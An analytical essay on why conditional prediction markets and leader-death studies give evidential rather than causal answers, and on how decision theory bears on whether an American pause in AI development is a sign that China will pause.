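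Writing a story for all four boxes takes more work than writing two. Lifland said that moving *AI 2027*'s events by even a year or two would have taken a lot of rewriting. But the extra stories can be short. A page on how an American lead would go if AGI favoured autocracies, and another on how a Chinese lead would go if it didn't, would make RAND's report much more useful to readers comparing the two countries.

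Authors who already know which ending they want may still steer each story towards it. Tabletop exercises offer a partial remedy, and Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 of them. Organisers could give many groups of players the same situation, randomly choose which groups must begin by slowing down, and let each group play to its own ending. Players might not decide as real presidents would, and the umpires' beliefs about AI would still influence the results. But the games would show how often slowing down helped, and some slowdowns would presumably fail.

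## What betting markets and deaths in office show about political leaders

Players in a tabletop exercise only pretend to govern, but politics offers two kinds of evidence about real leaders, neither of which is yet available for AI. People can bet on what will happen under a particular candidate, and dozens of national leaders have died in office at times that had little to do with how their countries were doing.

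### Bets that count only if a leader wins

A conditional market takes bets on an outcome and cancels them unless a stated condition comes true. One contract might pay $1 if a war starts after candidate A wins an election, and refund its buyers if A loses. A second contract would do the same for candidate B, and voters could compare the prices. The economist Robin Hanson has promoted such markets since 1999 as a way to make decisions, and his 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, list the choice of a US president among their uses. In the full version, which he calls futarchy, voters choose the goals and the government adopts whatever policies traders expect to achieve them.

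A trader who buys the first contract at a price of q gains and loses nothing if A loses. If A wins, the contract is worth P(war | A wins) on average. The trader's expected profit is therefore

P(A wins) × (P(war | A wins) − q).

Traders profit by buying when the price is below the conditional probability P(war | A wins) and selling when it is above, so they push the price towards that probability. The price therefore has an evidential reading rather than an interventional one.

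*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a LessWrong post by Anders_H (2015), gives an example in which the two readings differ. Hillary Clinton is running against Jeb Bush in 2016, and voters want to know which of them is more likely to cause a North Korean nuclear attack. Kim Jong-un may or may not survive a rebellion. An infallible demon announces that the world is in one of seven equally likely states, and that in each of them the election does not affect whether an attack happens.

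| | Clinton wins | Bush wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kim stays in power (4 states) | 2 states, 1 attack | 2 states, 1 attack |
| Kim falls (3 states) | 1 state, no attack | 2 states, no attack |
| All states | 3 states, 1 attack | 4 states, 1 attack |

Clinton wins and an attack follows in one of the seven equally likely states, so a contract on that combination is worth 1/7 of its payout. Dividing by her 3/7 chance of winning gives a 1/3 chance of attack if she wins. The same calculation for Bush gives 1/4. Voters who trusted the market would therefore choose Bush, but the chance of attack is 2/7 whichever candidate is put in office. The confounder is whether Kim stays in power, which he does in two thirds of the states where Clinton wins and half of those where Bush wins.

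The prices differ even though every trader in the example knows that the election has no effect. A trader who sold the conditional Clinton contract at the causal figure, 2/7 of its payout, would lose an average of almost 5 cents on the dollar if Clinton won.

One reader objected that the gap disappears if people trade after learning Kim's fate. If he has survived, the chance of attack is 1/2 under either candidate, and if he has fallen, it is zero. Anders_H agreed that the problem arises only if people trade first, the confounder becomes known next, and the decision comes last. Much of the later dispute is about how often that order occurs and whether anybody can prevent it.

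The blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), found a real market with a similar problem, though it used play money. The market put the chance of a nuclear launch in 2022 at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and at an implied 5.4% if it did not. Dynomight thought a no-fly zone probably would raise the risk, because NATO and Russian planes might clash and the conflict might escalate. But a declaration would also reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had realised, and aggressive leaders might send tanks as well. The prices do not show how much of the added risk comes from the no-fly zone and how much comes from having leaders who would declare one.

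### Two coins

One possible solution is for the government to promise in advance to base its decision only on the market prices. A rebellion in North Korea could then affect the decision only through those prices. Anders_H thought this would work in theory.

It fails because prices respond to news. Dynomight's 2022 post explains this with the example of appeals from banned blog commenters. The blogger reads an appeal only if a market gives it more than a 25% chance of success. Suppose the price is 30% and a trader who thinks the true chance is 20% considers betting against the appeal. If the trader is right, the price will probably fall below 25% and the market will cancel the bet. If the trader is wrong, the bet will stand and lose. Doubters therefore don't bet, and the price is too high.

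In 2025 Dynomight turned the argument into a puzzle about two coins, and Bolton Bailey ran it as a real market on the play-money site Manifold. Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* reproduces the rules. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Twenty-four hours before trading ends, everyone learns which kind coin B is. After trading ends, the coin with the higher price is flipped. Contracts on that coin pay $1 if it lands heads, and buyers of the other contract get their money back.

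Everybody knew that coin A was slightly more likely to land heads than coin B. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter, reports that traders nevertheless pushed B up to 90%. If the announcement revealed that B was the always-heads coin, its price would jump, the market would flip it, and their contracts would pay. If B was the always-tails coin, its price would collapse and they would get a refund. A buyer could lose only if the market flipped the wrong coin after the announcement. If traders put the chance of that mistake at 14%, 90 cents was the fair price.

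Dynomight had predicted this result, which shows that a conditional price can be far from the causal figure even when every trader knows that figure exactly. It does not show that the market chose badly, because everybody knew what coin B was by the time the market closed. Picking the better coin then gives an 84% chance of heads, compared with 60% for committing to A at the start. But the early price could have misled anyone who acted on it. With no risk of a mistake, that price would approach $1 even if B had only a 10% chance of being the always-heads coin.

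Dynomight then described a version in which the distortion lasts until the end. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and a 1 in 30 chance that everybody learns what coin B is, so either is equally likely to happen first. A bet on B stands in 79.5% of cases (every case where the market closes first and 59% of the others) and pays in 59%, which makes the fair price about 74 cents. Half the time, the market closes first and the worse coin is flipped. Coin B is only one point worse in this example, but by the same calculation a trick coin with a 45% chance of heads would trade at 62 cents and still beat coin A.

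The Manifold article compares all this to gerrymandering, which is a real defect of elections but not a reason to abandon them. It argues that the coin market needs three artificial conditions: traders know the exact odds, the truth about one option comes out just before the decision, and the market's own price determines which bets count. The first condition seems unnecessary. Known odds make the error easy to see, but traders unsure of the odds would have the same incentive to buy a contract that refunds them after bad news. The second is common in politics, where campaigns last for months and produce news almost every day.

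### What Hanson's replies require

Hanson's first reply, *Decision Conditional Prices Reflect Causal Chances*, argues that prices are more than crude correlations, because traders use everything they know about causes. If the traders and the decision-maker have the same information and the same theory of how to decide, they will agree on what each option would lead to, and the price will be the figure the decision-maker wants. The argument also works if the traders know more, but it fails if the decision-maker does, because the decision then reveals something the traders had not taken into account.

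When traders disagree about which kind of probability to use, Hanson expects the most accurate kind to prevail because traders who use the others will lose money. But in the Clinton example, the trader who uses the causal figure loses money. The two kinds agree only when the decision reveals nothing new, and Hanson's better argument is about when that happens. Suppose a decision-maker gathers all the relevant information and then applies a mechanical rule to it. Anyone who has seen the same information learns nothing more from the choice, just as anyone who knows Kim's fate learns nothing about an attack from the election.

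In his second reply, Hanson accepts that both coin markets produce badly biased prices. He attributes the bias to the order of events, in which a price comes first, then information, then a decision. He had named this problem "decision selection bias" years earlier, and two of his fixes are in the 2002 slides. He would let decision-makers and their advisers trade, so that prices reflect what they know. He would also have decision-makers announce exactly when they will decide, and use the prices from just before then. If the decision date isn't known in advance, as in Dynomight's second version, he would open a new market before each possible date and add "wait" to the options.

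These fixes suit a company board considering whether to fire its chief executive. The directors can trade, if the law allows it, and they can set the time of their vote. An election also has a fixed date, but millions of voters make the decision, and each knows something about the state of the country that no trader has seen. A reader of Hanson's first reply raised this objection, writing that his argument has almost no force when the decision is itself a statistic about millions of people.

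*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* (2026) argues that the bias can survive even when the market alone makes the decision. Suppose someone proposes spending half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square. The statue would do slight harm, but traders may believe that the market would approve it only if the economy was strong. Approval would then be a sign of a strong economy, so the contract for approval trades higher and the bull gets built. A bailout could be rejected because approving one would suggest that a crisis was near. These beliefs sustain themselves because traders who ignored them would lose money.

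There is little evidence that this happens in practice. The post cites Ford's internal markets from the mid-2000s, where employees bet on whether customers would like a new feature if the company tested it. Prices for the less popular features were much too high, perhaps because employees assumed Ford would test only promising ideas. But Ford told the economists who studied the markets that some of the features never reached customers and it may have refunded those bets, which could also explain the prices.

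### Deciding by chance

Randomising the decision removes the bias. If a coin toss had determined which contract stood in Bailey's market, a bet on coin B would have been equally likely to count whether B was good or bad, and its fair price would have been 59 cents. If a lottery picked the president, the Clinton and Bush contracts would both trade at 2/7.

Nobody wants to govern by lottery, so Dynomight suggested doing it rarely. The decision-maker rolls a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, everybody gets a refund and the decision-maker is free to use the prices. On 20, the bets count and a coin toss makes the decision. Traders profit only in the cases that chance decides, so they should bet on what each option would cause. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes the same thing with a 0.1% chance of a random decision. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what one would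 expect on learning of it.)

A trader has little reason to spend an hour on research that will pay off one time in a thousand. According to the post, the prize money can grow to match. A market that would normally need a $10,000 subsidy would need $10 million, but an insurer could supply that for slightly more than $10,000 because it would pay out so rarely. The organiser could also announce a thousand markets, only one of which will count, and let traders use the same money in all of them. Readers replied that somebody still has to tie up the capital, and that traders would want extra compensation for such long odds.

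Manipulating a market is also cheaper when its bets rarely count. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes a hypothetical bad contractor, Pork, Inc., that bids up the market on whether the government should hire it. Bets count only in the 1% of cases decided by a coin toss, and half of those tosses go against Pork and cancel its bets. In the other 99% of cases, officials follow the higher price four times out of five. By the post's calculation, Pork could risk about 160 times the value of the contract and still come out ahead. Supporters of randomising reply that larger prizes would attract other traders to correct the price. That is true on average, but few traders can stake a thousand times their usual sum, so a rich manipulator would keep some advantage.

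If the government decides 5% of cases at random but every bet still counts, the bias hardly shrinks. A policy that the government would have approved in 90% of good times would still be approved in 88% of them. To reduce the bias further, the market has to pay out only on the random cases, or pay more on them. Dynomight's blogger, for instance, could read a tenth of the low-priced appeals, chosen at random, and make the bets on those ten times larger.

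Theorists have reached similar conclusions. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a proof by Othman and Sandholm that in some decision markets a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by causing a worse option to win. The trader earns money only on the option that wins, and may earn more by correcting a badly mispriced option than by supporting the best one. The paper also cites work by Yiling Chen on why these markets need randomised decisions. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) distinguishes forecasts about actions that might be taken from forecasts about actions that never will be. No outcome can prove the second kind wrong, so forecasters have a reason to judge an option honestly only if it has some chance of being chosen.

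This works only if the people making the decision agree to it. A reader of *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* wanted to know how likely Apple would be to win if it sued him, and pointed out that he could not make Apple toss a coin to decide whether to sue. Voters are just as unlikely to agree to choose a president by rolling a die.

Sometimes chance nearly decides who leads. Hanson has suggested election markets that count only if the vote is nearly tied, since small accidents could then have produced either winner. Dynomight likes the idea but notes that a narrow result can have its own effects. For example, if a candidate who likes to undermine elections loses narrowly, this might lead to riots that a clear defeat would not. A leader's death in office has the same advantage of being accidental, and such deaths have happened often enough for economists to study.

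### Leaders who died in office

Comparing a country before and after an ordinary change of leader is misleading because the economy helps determine when leaders leave. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* notes that coups are less likely when growth is good and that American presidents are less likely to win re-election in a recession.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore looked at leaders whose rule ended with a natural or accidental death. Their data covered 1,108 national leaders from 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these, 105 died in office: 65 of natural causes, 12 in accidents and 28 by assassination. They left out the assassinations, because a killing may be a response to conditions in the country. That left 77 deaths, of which 62 had good enough growth data. Five of those 62 came too soon after another leader's death, so the main results rest on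 57.

The leaders who died were about eight years older than the typical leader in power, but the method only requires the timing of their deaths to be random. Two checks suggest that it was. Economic growth did not predict when leaders would die, and when Jones and Olken treated each death as if it had happened five or six years earlier, they found no unusual change in growth.

For each death they compared average growth in the five years before with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death itself. Growth moves around a great deal anyway, so the question is whether it moves more than usual when a leader dies. It does. The variance of the change was 31% larger than it would normally be. Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, and the size of the leader effect follows from

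6 × √(0.31 / 5) ≈ 1.5.

A leader one standard deviation above average, or better than about five leaders in six, raises annual growth by roughly 1.5 percentage points. This estimate assumes that a leader's quality is unrelated to the successor's. If successors tend to resemble the leaders they replace, the true effect is larger.

Growth hardly changed on average after a leader's death, falling by 0.1 percentage points, but some countries did better and others did worse. In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% afterwards. In Mozambique, it averaged −7.7% under Samora Machel and 2.4% after he died. The evidence that leaders matter is the unusual size of the changes in both directions, not a tendency for growth to improve.

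The effect appeared in autocracies, where a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changed growth by about 2.1 percentage points a year. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Jones and Olken's explanation is that a democratic leader has to work with legislatures, courts and rival parties, so replacing one person changes less. Consistent with this, the effect was strong in autocracies without political parties and absent in the others. It was also much stronger in autocracies without a legislature. Jones and Olken call this evidence suggestive, because the features of a political system tend to go together and are hard to separate. The poorest countries showed no leader effect on average, perhaps because their states were too weak to carry out any leader's policies.

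The study measures what happens when chance removes a leader and the country finds a successor in its usual way. Installing a particular person is a different intervention, so the study cannot show which leader would be better. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate each leader's contribution separately. Of about 650 leaders who had served at least three years, only around 45 had an effect on growth that they could distinguish from zero. Average growth during a leader's time in office was a worse guide to that leader's contribution than assuming that all leaders are equally good. Their method attributes only about a sixth of any unusual growth to the leader. Autocrats were not over-represented among the 45, because growth in autocracies is so erratic that even a large effect is hard to detect.

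Economists have data on more than a thousand political leaders and can still seldom tell a good one from a lucky one. The contest to lead AI has had only a handful of leaders, for short periods, so judging countries or companies by how AI has gone while they led is probably even less reliable.

The effect of leaders on rare disasters is even harder to measure. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after leaders died, but they warn that wars are so rare that they might have missed an effect in their sample. The disasters that people fear from AI have never happened. We also can't tell from growth rates under post-war governments how much the leader of a new technology matters. The finding about constraints may still apply by analogy, in which case it would matter more who leads AI if nobody can check the leader.

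### Testing a forecast about AI

Forecasters have asked many questions about who will lead in AI but few about what effects that would have. The Information reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in the following year, and that two Manifold markets had Google DeepMind as the favourite to develop it first. These prices do not measure whether either result would be good.

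A Manifold market from 2026 seems to come closer. Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* had Anthropic at 55% and OpenAI at 48% in May. A reader might conclude that Anthropic is the most dangerous company to have in front. But the market estimates the chance that Anthropic was responsible given a disaster, and the reader needs the chance of a disaster given that Anthropic leads. If whoever leads is the one responsible, Bayes' rule connects them:

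P(disaster | Anthropic leads) / P(disaster) = P(Anthropic responsible | disaster) / P(Anthropic leads).

The 55% figure has to be compared with Anthropic's overall chance of leading. If that chance is also 55%, Anthropic is as dangerous as the average leader. If it is 70% (an invented figure), a disaster is about a fifth less likely than average when Anthropic leads. The market's creator, writing in *AI Doom Markets*, picked Anthropic because it looked likely to be the first to start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. That is a reason to expect Anthropic to lead, but it isn't evidence that the company is careless.

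Even the corrected figure would be evidence about the kind of world in which Anthropic leads, rather than a measure of the effect of its leading. Anthropic might be more likely to lead in worlds where safety requires little sacrifice, or in worlds where it has dropped its safeguards. The prices are also too unreliable to correct. Only nine people had traded on the Manifold market. In April, when eight had, OpenAI's price was 24%, half its later price. The prices of all the options add up to 365%, although the market is meant to resolve to the organisation that developed the decisive system. Nobody could collect on a correct bet on human extinction, so traders also lack the profit motive that is supposed to make prices accurate.

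Metaculus' *US-China AI Treaty?* has a better design but concerns a policy rather than a leader. Eleven forecasters put the chance of an AI treaty between the two countries at 1% if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and at 5% if it did not. The condition was met, no treaty followed, and the site annulled the question about the other case. Those figures could arise even if banning TikTok or forcing its sale had no effect on the chance of a treaty. For example, a treaty might have a 10% chance when relations are warm and none when they are cold. If relations are warm in 10% of cases with a ban or forced sale and 50% of cases without one, the forecasts come out at 1% and 5%.

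An older pair of questions is closer to a claim about leadership. Metaculus' *Frontier AI lab in China before 2026?* (2023) asked when weakly general AI would arrive if China had a frontier laboratory before 2026, and when it would arrive if China did not. Fast progress everywhere could make both a Chinese frontier laboratory and weakly general AI arrive sooner, so an earlier date in the first case would not mean that Chinese laboratories had caused it.

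A more useful market would be about a specific policy that could affect who leads AI, decided by a close vote on a set date. Traders could bet on how many months Chinese models will trail American ones in two years, and the bets would stand only if the Senate passed or rejected a chip-export bill by one or two votes. Trading would continue until the roll call, and senators' staff could take part if the law let them. A market on leadership itself couldn't work this way, because who leads AI depends on thousands of separate decisions rather than a single vote.

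The alternative is to ask about each confounder separately, which Anders_H rejected as impractical. Ten yes-or-no confounders and two possible leaders would require 2,048 markets, and nearly all of them would end in refunds. AI may make this more practical. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and a machine can answer 2,048 questions without needing 2,048 groups of traders. But the first open question on his list is whether AI can make good conditional forecasts. Testing this will be slow, because only one of the 2,048 combinations will ever happen.

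## Whether one country's restraint is a sign that its rival will hold back

When a government decides whether to pause its own AI development, it shows how a government in its position behaves. Its rival is in a somewhat similar position, so the decision may be evidence of what the rival will do. Some philosophers think a decision-maker should weigh such evidence when choosing what to do, even if the choice has no influence on the rival.

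Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China" before negotiating a joint slowdown. The usual objection to an American pause is that China would carry on and overtake the United States. Graylin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, dismisses the belief that China would carry on if America slowed down.

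China might pause around the same time as America because the American pause persuaded it, because the same frightening incident alarmed both governments, or because the two governments reason alike. In each case an American pause would be a sign of a Chinese one, but only in the first would it help cause the Chinese pause.

### Persuading China

Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that China is having its own debate about whether it can prioritise safety without losing the race. If America showed that it took safety seriously, the Chinese factions that favour caution might be freer to act. People seem to respond to their rivals' moves, as the players in the laboratory race did.

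American restraint could also make China less likely to hold back. A pause would give China a chance to catch up, and it would shorten America's lead by far more than the few days Alexander estimated for safety rules. If Beijing expected the Americans to stay paused whatever it did, it would also have less reason to make a deal. Lifland's plan partly addresses this, because America would end its pause if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race.

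China's reaction in September 2026 to talk of a slowdown was not encouraging. After Amodei called for slower progress, analysts quoted in Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) called the idea an attempt by the front-runners to turn a temporary lead into lasting barriers. A foreign ministry spokesman, asked about Amodei's warning against a Chinese lead, criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

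But this was a poor test of what a pause would do. Amodei's essay also supported export controls on chips for China, and the newspaper pointed out that Anthropic had not slowed its own work. A company that actually stopped training new models would lose money and perhaps its position, so Beijing would find it harder to dismiss the pause as a commercial manoeuvre.

The two governments have since moved a little closer. In *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, Forlini (2026) reported that experts did not expect the leaders' September summit to produce an AI slowdown. The summit did produce a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for AI incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. In November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human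 control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, adds that Trump spoke the next day of "joint guardrails". A few days earlier the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal had warned that AI could threaten human survival after an intelligence explosion, though it did not call for slowing down. Beijing therefore seems willing to talk about the danger. Since America has not paused, nobody knows how it would respond to a pause.

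### Reacting to the same incident

Now suppose that persuasion plays no part. A serious AI incident happens with probability 0.5, and both governments learn of it. After an incident, each pauses with probability 0.6, and without one, each pauses with probability 0.1. Neither pays any attention to what the other does. (These numbers are invented.)

| | America pauses | America continues |
|---|---|---|
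| Incident (500 worlds) | 300 worlds, China pauses in 180 | 200 worlds, China pauses in 120 |
| No incident (500 worlds) | 50 worlds, China pauses in 5 | 450 worlds, China pauses in 45 |
| All worlds | 350 worlds, China pauses in 185 | 650 worlds, China pauses in 165 |

China pauses in 53% of the worlds where America does and in 25% of the others. An observer in a third country who heard only that America had paused should raise their estimate of the chance that China pauses from 35% to 53%. But if someone forced America to pause in all thousand worlds, China would still pause in 350 of them, as many as before.

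The correlation disappears once the observer knows whether there was an incident. After an incident, China pauses 60% of the time whether or not America does, and without one it pauses 10% of the time either way.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter of a pause wants to prepare an agreement now so that both governments could use it later if a warning shot made them more willing to stop. Most of that willingness would come from the incident, and the preparation would let them act on it.

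When rivals make similar announcements in real life, it is hard to tell whether one persuaded the others or the same event alarmed them all. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within nine hours on 12 September. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) notes that an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a dire warning about AI, which could have moved all of them. But Elon Musk was answering Dario Amodei's essay when he wrote "Dario is right". Shared alarm may explain why the rivals agreed, but the essay better explains why they said so on the same day.

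### Newcomb's problem and the tickle defence

Should an American president deciding whether to pause care about the gap between 53% and 25%? Philosophers have argued about this kind of question for decades, mostly through a puzzle called Newcomb's problem.

*Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price, 2011) uses a version of Newcomb's problem in which you may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor who is right about 99% of the time has already set the contents of the opaque box. It contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to leave the $1,000, and nothing if the predictor expected you to take it.

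In evidential decision theory, the right act is the one that would be the best news. If you take one box, there is a 99% chance that it holds the million, so you can expect $990,000. If you take both, you can expect only $11,000. In causal decision theory, the right act is the one with the best effects. The money is already in the box or it isn't, and either way taking both boxes leaves you $1,000 richer than taking one. Evidential decision theory weights outcomes by P(outcome | act) and causal decision theory by P(outcome | do(act)), so they differ on which of the two readings should guide a choice.

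Evidentialists often point out that people who take one box nearly always leave as millionaires. The philosopher David Lewis, who would have taken both boxes, called the dispute a standoff. He replied that their wealth proves nothing, because the predictor had rewarded them in advance for being irrational.

For the pause, suppose that the president scores the possible results out of 100, again with invented numbers.

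| | China pauses | China continues |
|---|---|---|
| America pauses | 80 | 40 |
| America continues | 90 | 50 |

Pausing lowers America's score by 10 points whatever China does, and a Chinese pause raises it by 40 points whatever America does. A causal decision theorist would therefore continue. But suppose the president takes the chance of a Chinese pause from the incident example, 53% if America pauses and 25% if it continues. Pausing then scores 61.1 on average and continuing scores 60.2. The correlation seems to justify pausing, even though the pause has no effect on China.

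Few evidentialists would accept that calculation, and Fisher's theory about smoking helps to explain why. *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend 2022) describes how, even if Fisher had been right that a gene was to blame for the cancer, a naive evidentialist would have given up smoking to avoid being the sort of person who gets it. The philosopher Ellery Eells replied in 1982 with the tickle defence of evidential decision theory, which holds that the gene would presumably work by producing a craving, or "tickle", for a cigarette. People deciding whether to smoke can already feel whether they have the tickle, and once they take that into account, they learn nothing more about the gene from their decision.

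In the pause example, the incident corresponds to the gene, and the president has usually heard about it. If it happened, China will pause with probability 0.6 whatever the president decides, so pausing scores 64 and continuing scores 74. The evidentialist therefore agrees with the causal theorist that continuing is better. The president doesn't need to know about the incident if it affects the decision only by frightening the president's advisers and the president can see how frightened they are. Their fear then serves as the tickle.

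The defence works only if the correlation disappears given everything the decision-maker knows, a condition Stern states in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*. Suppose officials frightened by an incident quietly left the best arguments for continuing out of the president's briefing. The president's choice could then still be evidence of the incident, even though the president knew nothing about it. The defence can also fail if a Newcomb predictor is accurate enough, for example if it foresees both people's inclinations and whether they will follow them.

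Vassend argues that evidentialists can't always match causal reasoning by holding confounders fixed. He imagines someone who has a computer that usually works and doesn't know how to repair it. Leaving the computer alone won't change its chance of working, and tinkering will lower that chance. An evidentialist has trouble saying both, because the overall chance is an average over everything the owner might do. If every other option is worse, that average must be lower than the chance if the owner leaves the computer alone, so leaving it alone appears to raise the chance. But this problem is about how to describe doing nothing, and the president can compare the two scores without solving it.

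### Two governments that think alike

The tickle defence helps less when the common cause is the reasoning itself. A president can notice a craving or a frightened adviser before deciding, but can't know an argument's conclusion before working through it.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) discusses an extreme case, a prisoner's dilemma between copies. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The table of pauses has this structure from America's side. In the paper's version, the players are computer programs with identical source code, so they must make the same choice even though neither can influence the other.

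An evidentialist cooperates, because cooperating is evidence that the copy will too. A causal theorist defects, because this player's action does not affect the copy's choice. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) sets out a third view, that a player should make the choice that would be best if every instance of the same decision procedure made it. Its supporters also cooperate, but for a different reason. They and the evidentialists choose differently in Newcomb's problem if both boxes are transparent and the chooser can see the million. An evidentialist then takes both boxes, because the choice no longer gives any evidence about their contents, while a functional decision theorist still takes one.

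If American intelligence already knows what Beijing has decided, an American pause provides no further evidence about that decision, and an evidentialist president would continue, as in the case of the transparent boxes. If Beijing waits to see what America does, its response is an ordinary effect of the American choice and counts under both theories. The argument from similar reasoning matters most when each government decides without knowing the other's choice.

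Governments are not copies, so the president needs to know how much similarity is enough. Let s be the probability that China's leaders will follow the same reasoning to the same decision, and suppose that otherwise their decision has nothing to do with America's. An American pause then raises the probability of a Chinese pause by s. It costs 10 points, and a Chinese pause is worth 40, so an evidentialist should pause if

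40 × s > 10,

or if s is more than one in four. If pausing cost 30 points instead, s would have to exceed three in four.

A one-in-four chance is less modest than it may sound, because s doesn't count agreement by coincidence. If each government independently had a 10% chance of pausing, they would make the same choice 82% of the time, but s would be zero. Both countries may go years without pausing even if neither one's decision is evidence about the other's.

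There are reasons to think s is small. America is ahead and China is behind, so the same argument can lead them to different choices. The supporter in Alexander's dialogue thinks China's incentive to pause is stronger because it is losing. The two countries may also fear different things. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies have begun to take human-level AI seriously, but not superintelligence. If America paused because it feared superintelligence, its reasons might do little to persuade Beijing. That could change quickly, and the warning in the party's journal suggests the change may have begun.

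### Correlations in the mind

A more basic objection is that the correlation may exist only in the president's mind. Stern observes in *The Chances of Choices* that a person can rationally treat two things as evidence about each other while believing they are causally independent. A president might wonder whether any great power would ever voluntarily give up a military advantage. An American pause would show that this can happen, which would make a Chinese pause seem more likely. A historian who already knew the answer would learn nothing about China from the American decision. The two differ only in what they know, and it seems strange for a country to give up an advantage because its president knows less history.

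Evidentialists can reply that every decision depends on somebody's incomplete knowledge. The causal theorist's estimate that China will pause 35% of the time is a judgement too, and a president cannot act on facts that only a historian knows. Price also argues that causation itself is partly subjective. In his view, believing that one thing causes another partly means letting that belief guide what we expect if we act. He sides with the evidentialists when the predictor seems almost supernatural, and with the causal theorists in more realistic cases.

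Stern suggests that the two camps' underlying disagreement may be about what counts as a choice. If a genuine choice must be free of earlier influences, it can't be evidence of them, and an evidentialist who accepts this can end up giving the same advice as a causal decision theorist. But a genuine choice can still be evidence of upbringing and circumstances if they can shape it.

The evidentialists' reply seems fair, since people have only their own beliefs to act on, but it doesn't make s any easier to estimate. No president can observe how Beijing would reason about a secret decision, and one who already wanted a pause could easily rationalize raising the estimate from 10% to 30%. Two governments choosing an AI policy also resemble Price's realistic cases much more than his supernatural ones, which is a reason to give the correlation little weight.

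### Advice from outside

Most people who argue about a pause are not deciding for a government. For an adviser who recommends a treaty, an export rule or a law that forces companies to stop, the relevant question is what would happen if the government adopted it.

On this question evidential and causal theorists can agree. An evidentialist adviser asks what the recommendation itself is evidence of, given everything the adviser already knows. Someone who knows that an incident occurred should expect China to pause 60% of the time, with or without the American law. Someone who doesn't know should expect 35% either way, because the recommendation can't reveal an incident that the adviser hasn't heard about and that hasn't influenced the advice. The gap between 53% and 25% is useful to an observer who learns of an American pause and nothing else, but neither theory lets the adviser count it as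 a benefit of forcing one. (An adviser could still believe that a counterpart in Beijing thinks the same way, but the counterpart would also need to have the ear of China's leaders.)

The adviser should instead look for something that changes what China does. In the incident example, both governments always learned of the incident. Suppose it happens in an American laboratory and that, without a report from America, Beijing would hear of it only half the time. China would then pause after 35% of such incidents. If America reported each one through the new channel and Beijing believed the reports, China would pause after 60% of them, even if America never paused. Convincing Beijing is the difficult part, so it makes sense that the Institute for Progress wants the American government to use its dialogue with China to prepare ways for each side to verify what the other is doing.
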